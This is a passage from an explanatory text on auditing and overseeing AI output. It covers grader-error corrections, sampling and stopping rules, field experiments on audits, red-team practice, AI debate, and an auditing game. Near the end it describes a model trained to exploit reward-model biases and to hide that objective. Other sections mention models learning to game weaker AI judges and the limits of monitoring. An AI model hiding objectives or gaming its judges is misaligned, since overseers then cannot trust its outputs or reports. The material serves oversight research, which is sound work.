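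Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI models that grade other models' answers. (The paper estimates the share of correct answers, so its "sensitivity" is this formula's specificity, and vice versa.) It also shows how to allow for the sometimes large uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If the company had estimated its reviewer's rates from 100 analyses known to be wrong and 100 known to be sound, the corrected figure of 10% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

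Most of that margin comes from the 100 sound analyses, because sound work is so much more common that a small error in the false rejection rate has a large effect. Using 160 sound analyses and 40 wrong ones would narrow the margin to about 6 points without increasing the total. Lee and colleagues suggest first trying the grader on about ten items of each kind and using the results to choose the split.

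The correction fails when the checker cannot tell wrong work from sound work. For the reviewer who rejects 115 analyses without opening them, the catch rate (11.5%) and the specificity (88.5%) add up to 100%, so the formula divides by zero.

A check that never rejects anything is just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Anyone who applied the zero-failure rule to the gate's results would have concluded that fewer than 3% of the conversations had a problem.

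The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An AI model also graded the conversations and often noticed defects, but nobody had connected its grades to the gate. In a later set, the model left notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. The numbers come from one company's product, and the company's employees decided what counted as a defect. Still, the case shows why a company should find out what a check can reject before treating a clean record as evidence.

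### Choosing what to audit and when to stop

An auditor with time to check 100 analyses can often learn more by dividing the full set into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose the company wants to estimate the total cost of errors in the 918 analyses that passed the rubric. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about 22 of the 200 important analyses, where each mistake costs $10,000. Sampling 80 important analyses and 20 minor ones instead would roughly halve the margin of error in the estimated loss, from about $239,000 to $123,000.

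The auditor must then weight each group by its real size. About 8% of the stratified sample would be wrong, compared with 3.9% of all 918 analyses, because the sample overrepresents important analyses and more of those are wrong.

Each group also needs its own sample-size calculation. If five in six answers are simple counts and the rest are claims about causes, a random sample of 299 contains only about 50 claims about causes. If all 299 are right, the company can claim an error rate below 1% overall, but only below about 6% for claims about causes.

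An auditor can also examine analyses one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough, provided the stopping rule was fixed in advance. Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. Suppose the company wants to know whether the error rate among the minor analyses is still about 2% or has risen to 10%. The auditor keeps a running ratio of how strongly the evidence favours 10% over 2%, starting at 1. Each wrong analysis multiplies the ratio by 5, because errors are five times as likely at the higher rate. Each sound analysis multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. Stopping when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19 keeps the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real rise at about 5% each.

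The auditor can stop after 35 sound analyses in a row, and each wrong one adds about 19 to the number of sound ones required. Three wrong among the first 25 are enough to raise the alarm. On average, the auditor checks about 50 analyses in a normal month, and fewer when errors have risen to 10%. A fixed sample with the same reliability would need 89.

### Correcting a model's grades with a few expert ones

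A cheap model can grade all 1,000 analyses the company produces each month, but its grades may be biased. An expert can grade only a few hundred, so the expert's estimate is unbiased but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The expert grades a random sample that the model has also graded, and the company subtracts the model's average error on that sample from the model's result on the rest.

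Suppose the expert examines 200 analyses and finds 20 wrong, or 10%. The model flags 18 of those 20 and 4 sound ones, for a total of 22, or 11%, so it overstates the error rate by 1 point. It flags 96 of the other 800 analyses, or 12%. Subtracting the 1 point gives an estimated error rate of 11%. The margin of error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the expert's sample alone. The expert would have to examine about 320 analyses to get the same margin without the model.

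A poor grader can widen the margin of error. If the model had caught 16 of the 20 and flagged 18 sound analyses, the margin would have been about 5.2 points, and the company would have done better to ignore the model's grades. PPI++, a later version of the method, weights the model's grades by how well they match the expert's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this weight approaches zero as the grader gets worse, so the estimate relies increasingly on the expert's sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula instead divides by a number that shrinks as the grader gets worse, so its results become very unstable.

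Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the formula in large samples, assuming the expert grades a randomly chosen set of items. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the expert's items differ from the rest, for example because they come from last year's work. The formula still works then if the grader's catch rate and specificity have stayed the same. A company that can afford fresh expert grades for a random part of its current output should therefore prefer prediction-powered inference.

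Stopping early, or using the first grades to choose which items the expert sees next, breaks the assumption behind most versions of the method. Newer versions allow for this, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

### Audits that change behaviour

Three field experiments show how people respond to audits. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

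Engineers measured theft by digging samples from the finished roads and estimating what the materials and labour had really cost. By this measure, 27.7% of reported spending was missing in villages without the announcement, and the announcement cut that share by about 8 percentage points. The effect did not differ significantly between villages audited during construction and those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit probably did more than anything the auditors corrected on site. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that the savings more than justified the cost.

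Even when an audit was guaranteed, about 20% of the money went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were poor record-keeping, such as missing receipts, which is hard to punish. Audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. They also made relatives of the project head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the auditors did not check who was hired. Olken cannot rule out that officials hired relatives because they worked harder, but he thinks nepotism partly replaced theft. The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed one, so it does not show how well a 20% chance would work.

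In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some presumably made them up. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year study of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). According to the research funder 3ie, 233 of the plants were in the new system.

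The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. Because the four changes were introduced together, nobody can tell how much the random repeat measurements achieved by themselves.

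The Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues (2011) separated the effect of an audit from that of a warning among more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance. Earlier audits and letters both led people to report more income, and the letters had a larger effect when they said an audit was certain.

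This increase came from income that only the taxpayer reported. Wages and other income that employers or banks reported directly to the authority showed hardly any evasion to begin with. Auditing something adds little if a second source already records it. The company can apply this by having its database, rather than the AI system, supply the number of customers in each analysis.

### When the system has nothing to lose

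The threat of an audit deters a person from cheating if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a contractor can save $1,000 by skipping a step, the company audits 5% of jobs, and an audit catches 70% of skipped steps. The company then catches 3.5% of skipped steps, so the penalty has to exceed about $28,600. A company can audit fewer jobs if it can impose a larger penalty.

This calculation doesn't apply to an AI model that isn't penalized and whose parameters stay the same between jobs. Making the vendor pay for errors found in a random audit helps only if the vendor then changes the model, the instructions or the checks on the output.

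The company could also tell the model in its instructions that experts may audit the work. This might help, since models learn from human writing in which people take more care when somebody is watching, or it might only make the analyses longer. The company can test this by adding this notice to a random half of the requests and having experts compare the error rates without knowing which requests included it.

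Training on audit results can replace deterrence if someone can adjust the model, the same errors keep coming back, and the auditors' verdicts are mostly right. It works more slowly than a threat because it can only respond to errors that auditors have already found, whereas Olken's announcement changed what village officials did before any auditor arrived. If the $200 reviewer examines 50 of the original 1,000 analyses a month, the company gets on average 3.5 real errors to learn from, along with about 2 false alarms.

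The reviewer would also approve 1.5 wrong analyses a month. If these all have the same fault, such as an unsuitable comparison group, training on the verdicts teaches the model that the fault is acceptable. As with a known rubric, the model may learn to avoid only the mistakes that the checker can catch. Training needs more accurate verdicts than estimation does, because the correction formula can fix an average but can't be used to identify which verdicts were wrong.

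The company should keep some audited analyses out of training and use them only to measure the error rate, because a system that does well on the examples it learned from may still be wrong as often as before on new ones.

### Who draws the sample

All these calculations assume that the items are a random sample. If a vendor picks 50 of the company's 1,000 analyses to show an auditor, it can easily find 50 good ones even though 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. The auditor could check all 50 without error and still learn nothing about the other 950.

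OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts was a selection of this kind. Out of roughly 4,000 problems posed, the company published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times. OpenAI disclosed the number of problems, which many announcements leave out. The model may have failed on the others, solved them in an uninteresting way or produced proofs that OpenAI didn't trust, so even if experts confirmed every published proof, nobody could calculate from the release how often the model solves an open problem.

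In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected 1,924 conjectures that recent mathematics preprints had presented as open. They randomly drew 200 of the preprints, then one conjecture from each. Three increasingly strong GPT models tried these conjectures in turn, each attempting only those the previous models had left unresolved.

The models produced claimed solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures: 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. When a new copy of the same model reviewed each solution, 84% passed. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the share of problems solved, because no expert verified the proofs and a reviewer of the same model may make the same mistakes as the solver. Experts could estimate that share by checking a random sample of the 125 solutions.

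The random sample still includes results that a company choosing what to publish would probably leave out. The models left 75 conjectures unresolved. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed review, a model judged about 60% to be objects that a specialist would try routinely. Some counterexamples, such as a graph with only one point, exploited a careless statement instead of refuting what the authors meant. A mathematician who gives such a model an ordinary open problem will get results like these.

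Because the researchers drew papers first, a conjecture that shared a paper with ten others was less likely to be selected than one that was alone in its paper. Their results therefore describe the conjectures in a typical paper, not the full set of 1,924. Anyone who draws a sample should decide beforehand whether it is meant to represent the typical manager's request, the typical analysis or the typical dollar at risk.

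After the work is finished, the auditor should draw the items at random from a complete numbered list that the producer cannot edit, and record the settings of the random number generator. If a file is missing or unreadable, the auditor should count it as a failure until somebody finds it. If the auditor replaced it with another item, the producer could hide bad work by losing the file.

### What random audits miss

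A random audit is very unlikely to find a rare disaster. If 1 analysis in 10,000 would lead the company to delete an irreplaceable database, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including one. To rule out a rate of 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean analyses, or 250 years of output. Expanding the audit is therefore pointless, and the company does better to add deletions to its list of actions that are always examined and to test the system on cases designed to make it fail.

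Errors often come in clusters because analyses share a method or a data source. If the auditor picks individual analyses at random from the whole month, the zero-failure rule still holds for that month. But auditors often check whole batches to save time. Suppose 300 clean analyses come from 30 batches of ten, and the analyses in each batch are always either all correct or all wrong. The auditor has made only 30 independent observations, so they can rule out error rates above about 10%, rather than above about 1%.

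In that case, any calculation of uncertainty has to treat the batch as the unit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from different reviewers were similar. The researchers calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers, not individual pairs of comments, because pairs from the same paper are not independent.

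Even a perfect sample of one month's work reveals little about a cause of error that has not yet appeared. If a data feed fails about once a year and spoils 120 analyses at once, the company should expect about eleven of its twelve monthly audits to be clean.

The system may also change after the audit. When the vendor updates its model, 299 clean analyses from the old version don't guarantee anything about the new one. The reviewer's catch rate may change too. Suppose 10% of the analyses are still wrong after an update, but the errors are harder to see and the reviewer now catches only 40% of them. The reviewer rejects 8.5% of the analyses. The formula with the old catch rate then gives an estimated error rate of 5.4%, so the manager wrongly concludes that errors have fallen by almost half.

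Fiedler found a more extreme case while comparing two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often. An AI grader was much worse at spotting mistakes in Gemma 3's answers than in Qwen 2.5's. When Fiedler corrected both scores using the grader's error rates on only one of the models, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points worse. Without any correction, Gemma 3 appeared to be only about 13 points worse, so this correction made the error larger.

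The company should restart its count of clean analyses whenever the model, its instructions or its data sources change. It should also measure the reviewer's catch rate again on the new version's work. Vendors do not always announce updates, so the company should audit a few analyses every week, even when nothing seems to have changed.

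## Adversarial probing by critics, opponents and red teams

A random audit will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 analyses. The company can instead pay somebody to look for faults. Whoever reads the objection only has to judge it, which they may be able to do even if they couldn't have found the fault themselves. In the analysis of the price rise, for example, once somebody had said where to look, a manager could open the sales data and see that cancellations also rose in the south.

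A critic is a person or model asked to find faults in someone else's work. In a debate, two experts or models argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. A red team attacks a whole system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. Critics and debates help only if whoever is judging can tell a good objection from a bad one, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Opposing experts in court

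In a common-law court, the opposing lawyer cross-examines an expert witness, often with questions suggested by another expert. The lawyer may ask which studies the witness left out, or why the witness gave a different opinion in an earlier case. A judge can evaluate the answers without knowing the witness's field. The Supreme Court gave judges a list of questions about expert testimony in *Daubert*, and also named vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional ways to attack testimony that is shaky but admissible.

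These methods work less well when the fault is technical. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's research. Some of the jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert, which made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling good research from bad. A reviewer who rejects more work at random gets much the same result, catching more bad work but also rejecting more good work.

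American federal judges can also appoint an expert, whom both sides may cross-examine. In a survey published by the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about one judge in five had ever done so. When they did, the outcome almost always agreed with the appointed expert. Such an expert isn't working for either side, but the judge is relying on one person's opinion instead of weighing two. In 1996, a judge in the litigation over silicone breast implants reduced this reliance on one opinion by appointing four scientists from different fields. About two years later, they reported that they had found no good evidence linking the implants to the diseases in question.

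Australian courts developed a third procedure, concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They then give evidence together. The judge goes through the disputed points one by one, and the experts can question each other. The judge doesn't have to work out which of the many differences between two long reports matter. English courts adopted a version in 2013. Judges and experts who have taken part mostly like it, but this doesn't show that verdicts became more accurate. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, they will list it among the points they agree on.

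### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

An organisation without an opponent can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan, whatever he or she really thinks of it. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

Sincere dissenters seem to help more than people assigned to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more original ideas after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of further reasons for their original view. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups with genuine disagreements searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with an appointed opponent.

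One likely reason is that everybody knows the devil's advocate would have objected anyway. A model instructed to find the worst mistake in every analysis has the same problem. If 20 of the 200 important analyses are wrong and the model objects to all 200, the reviewer learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to investigate every objection. A critic that is allowed to agree might object to 17 of the wrong analyses and 27 of the sound ones. Then 39% of the analyses it objected to would be wrong, compared with 10% of all 200.

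### How a debate can settle a question

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the alignment researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned the idea of opposing experts into a formal game with five steps.

1. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
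5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are only 6. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left.

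| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's counts for the halves add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Twenty halvings are enough for a range of about a million numbers. If Alice had given the right total, Bob could not have won this way, because he would eventually have had to dispute a correct count.

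In a two-statement debate, Alice makes a statement about a question, Bob replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Alice can win if she has a statement for which the judge will favour her whatever Bob replies. In a longer debate, she needs a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a winning next statement, and so on. A judge who can only check single answers quickly is limited to problems in the class NP, such as sudoku. If debates are of reasonable length and both sides play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real models do not play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

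"AI Safety via Debate" depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. Debate also needs some facts that neither side can fake. In the paper's first experiment, two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple program that had to recognise it. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Customer records can serve the same purpose for the company's analyses if the reviewer looks them up directly instead of accepting a debater's account of them.

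### The first experiments

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers usually run a comparison without one, called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In many experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, mostly student debaters, to argue about and judge questions on science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had verified. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. The debates were also about a third shorter.

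In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more successfully. In a third of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

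Khan and colleagues then got better results with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Stronger models helped weaker judges, and selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved the verdicts further, but these judges also could not see the text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much that mattered on nine kinds of task, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge could not see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer unaided, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge's own answer. Much of the early benefit therefore came from debaters quoting passages that the judge had never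 read. Such quoting is useful to a manager who has no time to read 300 pages of records, but the result doesn't show that debate helps somebody who has read the records and cannot follow the statistics.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an ordinary conversation with an AI system. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant chose correctly or not. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices and only slightly more of the right ones.

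### When one critique is enough

By 2026, researchers had a better idea of when an opponent helps a judge who can see all the material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic who could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer had no critic and did not have to defend a wrong answer.

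They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "wrong" and "sound". The F1 score for "wrong" is twice the number of correct "wrong" verdicts, divided by the number of times the judge said "wrong" plus the number of items that really were wrong. When most work is sound, macro-F1 is a stricter measure than accuracy. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 original analyses judges 90% of them correctly but has a macro-F1 of 47%. The $200 reviewer who read them all has a macro-F1 of 80%.

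| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

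The last column covers only correct verdicts. In the first three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said, for example by running through a suggested counterexample. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge often just summarised the disagreement, and the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

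The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler instruction, so the wording accounts for some of it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are very few to derive a rule from. Both conditions were missing in each of the two failures, so nobody can say whether one of them would have been enough.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, with little change in how many correct ones they rejected. Nearly all of this effect came from the critic's opening statement. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time, so a company can save money by asking for one critique instead of a full debate.

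Suppose the company adds such a critic to the review of its 200 important analyses, 20 of which are wrong. The reviewer alone catches 14 of the wrong ones and rejects 9 sound ones. The critic costs $10 per analysis and objects to 44. If the reviewer spends an extra $50 checking each objection, and then catches 17 wrong analyses and rejects 12 sound ones, the company pays $4,200 for the critic and the checks. It also loses $3,000 from the three additional false rejections, but avoids $30,000 in losses by catching three more wrong analyses, for a net benefit of $22,800. If the reviewer instead accepts every objection without checking it, the company rejects 27 sound analyses and the net benefit drops to $10,000.

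Before paying for this, the company can test the critic and the reviewer separately on old analyses whose faults an expert has already established. If the critic doesn't do better than the reviewer, it probably won't help. The company should then show the reviewer the critic's objections and see whether the reviewer checks them against the data or just repeats them. Each objection should name a file, row or calculation so that the reviewer knows what to check.

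### Human judges and weaker models

Programs and puzzles have answers that a computer can verify, and Elasky and colleagues used no human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known facts about science and technology. They recruited 507 participants for five experiments, and about half in each began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and each person judged one debate.

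Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. The improvement is real, but with so few judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss, so no company should accept work based on such a verdict alone.

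The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined judges from two of the experiments and kept only those who were at least 75% confident after the debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, among judges with mainstream views who assessed claims about COVID-19, 20% of those in consultancies remained wrong and became more confident, about twice the share in debates.

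Models gained less from the debates than people did. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's drop could be chance, but Gemma's is hard to explain by chance. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so reading the debates added little and could lead them to abandon a right answer. They were still right more often than people were.

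Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts verify them, and the questions required knowledge rather than long reasoning. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how a manager would judge a dispute about statistical methods. A persuasive opponent may also do harm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models arguing with unsure people were as persuasive when defending false claims as when defending true ones.

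### Experts who may change their minds

In most debates, the two sides keep arguing even if one has heard a convincing objection. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried a method closer to the Australian courts' joint statement. Two models look for the exact point on which they disagree, examine the evidence, and may adopt each other's answer. A weaker model then judges the result. On hard science and general-knowledge questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

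Jiang and colleagues concentrated on questions where one of the two models had the right answer, so picking a model at random would score about 50%. The standard debate did no better. In the cooperative version, both models may settle on the wrong answer, which leaves the judge with no dispute to notice. This version also assumes that the models broadly try to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues think that debate would be just as vulnerable if the models didn't, though an opponent with something to gain at least has a reason to object.

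Developers can also use debate to train a model, not just to check its answers. Training a model on an AI judge's verdicts tends to teach it the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, a model trained alone soon learned to exploit a weaker judge, while training with a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. But the critic could learn to exploit the judge too unless the researchers constrained the players. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that in some learning problems even a few wrong verdicts cause several times as many mistakes by the model. This is another reason verdicts used for training need to be especially accurate.

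### When nobody can find the wrong step

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can work out the correct count for every range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 theory allowed the honest side an amount of computing that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed debates that the honest side can win with much less computing, even against an opponent that has far more.

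A harder problem is what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument is wrong but neither side can say where. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor.

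Exactly one of her 100 statements is false. Bob knows this, but he would have to find a factor to identify which one, so he can only guess. Alice doesn't know which one it is either. If the judge rules against Bob because he can't name the false statement, Alice wins with a false conclusion. But if the judge distrusts every argument with 100 parts, honest experts with long arguments will lose. Bob could show the judge the quick test in this case, but on other questions he may have no such shortcut.

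Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob no longer has to find the false statement. He only estimates the probability that each statement is true. Since he has no idea which of the 100 is false, he gives each one 99%. Those estimates imply one false statement on average, so they already count against Alice's conclusion. To win, Alice has to choose a statement and show that Bob's estimate for it is wrong, which she can't do if she can't tell the false statement from the true ones.

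The mathematical guarantee holds only if the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change it. With 100 statements, an error of one percentage point in each adds up to one expected false statement, which is the entire amount in dispute in this example. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument also depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

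Giving the steps to different people doesn't solve the problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Each extra check also adds another chance that a sound argument will be rejected, as with repeated runs of a proof checker.

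A business analysis can have a milder form of the same fault. It may involve forty choices about which customers to leave out and how to handle missing dates, each defensible, that together push the result in one direction. A critic who challenges them one at a time will lose every argument. The company can instead ask for a second analysis with as few choices as possible and compare the totals. If they differ a lot, the system that made the forty choices should have to explain why.

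### Red-teaming a system

A critic comments on existing work, while a red team makes up new situations, including ones that may not occur in ordinary use for years. The company could give its AI system a table with two columns swapped, a question that assumes the answer, or a database wrongly labeled as unneeded, and see what the system recommends.

The team first needs a scope that defines what it is testing and what counts as a failure. For example, the team could look for any request from an ordinary manager that leads the system to recommend deleting data the company must keep. The test should use the version, instructions and tools that managers will have in March. A scope such as "see whether the system is safe" is too vague to act on. The scope should also list what the team did not test. If the team tried only English requests and clean data feeds, the report must not suggest that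 requests in German or damaged feeds are safe. For anything the system could really delete or send, the team should work on a copy and agree beforehand on who can stop the exercise.

The attack budget is the time, money, skill and access that the team receives. It should reflect what could go wrong and who might cause it. Two trainees with an afternoon can imitate careless managers fairly well, but not a determined outsider with specialist skills who can make a hundred thousand automated attempts.

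The team should record every attempt, including those that find no fault, with the exact input, the version and settings, and the number of repetitions. Without the unsuccessful attempts, nobody can tell whether the team found three faults in ten attempts or in ten thousand. Models can respond differently to the same input, so the team should also report how often each fault occurs, such as in 4 of 50 repetitions. These rates apply to the inputs the team chose, not to ordinary use. If 40 of 4,000 hostile requests succeed, that doesn't mean 1% of the managers' analyses are wrong.

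Suppose a red team makes 4,000 attempts and finds nothing. If one kind of attempt works once in 10,000 tries and the team spent its entire budget on that kind, it had a 67% chance of missing it. Someone who makes 100,000 such attempts will almost certainly find it. If the team never thought of that kind of attempt, its 4,000 failed attempts are no evidence about whether it works. The zero-failure bounds for random audits do not apply here, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of the attacks that will occur.

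A null result is stronger evidence if the team found faults in an earlier version, or found planted faults, because that shows it can find them. A second team working independently can help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found about half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

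After a repair, the team should repeat the successful attempts and then try new variations on them, because a repair that blocks one wording may leave the fault intact for all the others.

### An auditing game

Red-teamers rarely know how many faults they missed. In an auditing game, one group builds a fault into a model and other groups try to find it, so the organisers can tell which groups missed it.

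Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users. They wrote documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to disclose the objective when asked.

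Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

Most companies that buy an AI system are in the fourth team's position. They can reduce the gap by asking the vendor to let an outside auditor examine the parameters and training data. But four teams are too few to establish how often such audits succeed. Three successes out of three would not be surprising even if the true success rate were 40%. The teams also knew that they were playing an auditing game, which gave them a reason to keep looking after the first few harmless results. An auditor of an ordinary system doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Since every team examined the same altered model, the game provides little evidence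 of how often auditors would report a problem in a sound one.

### Systems that recognise a test

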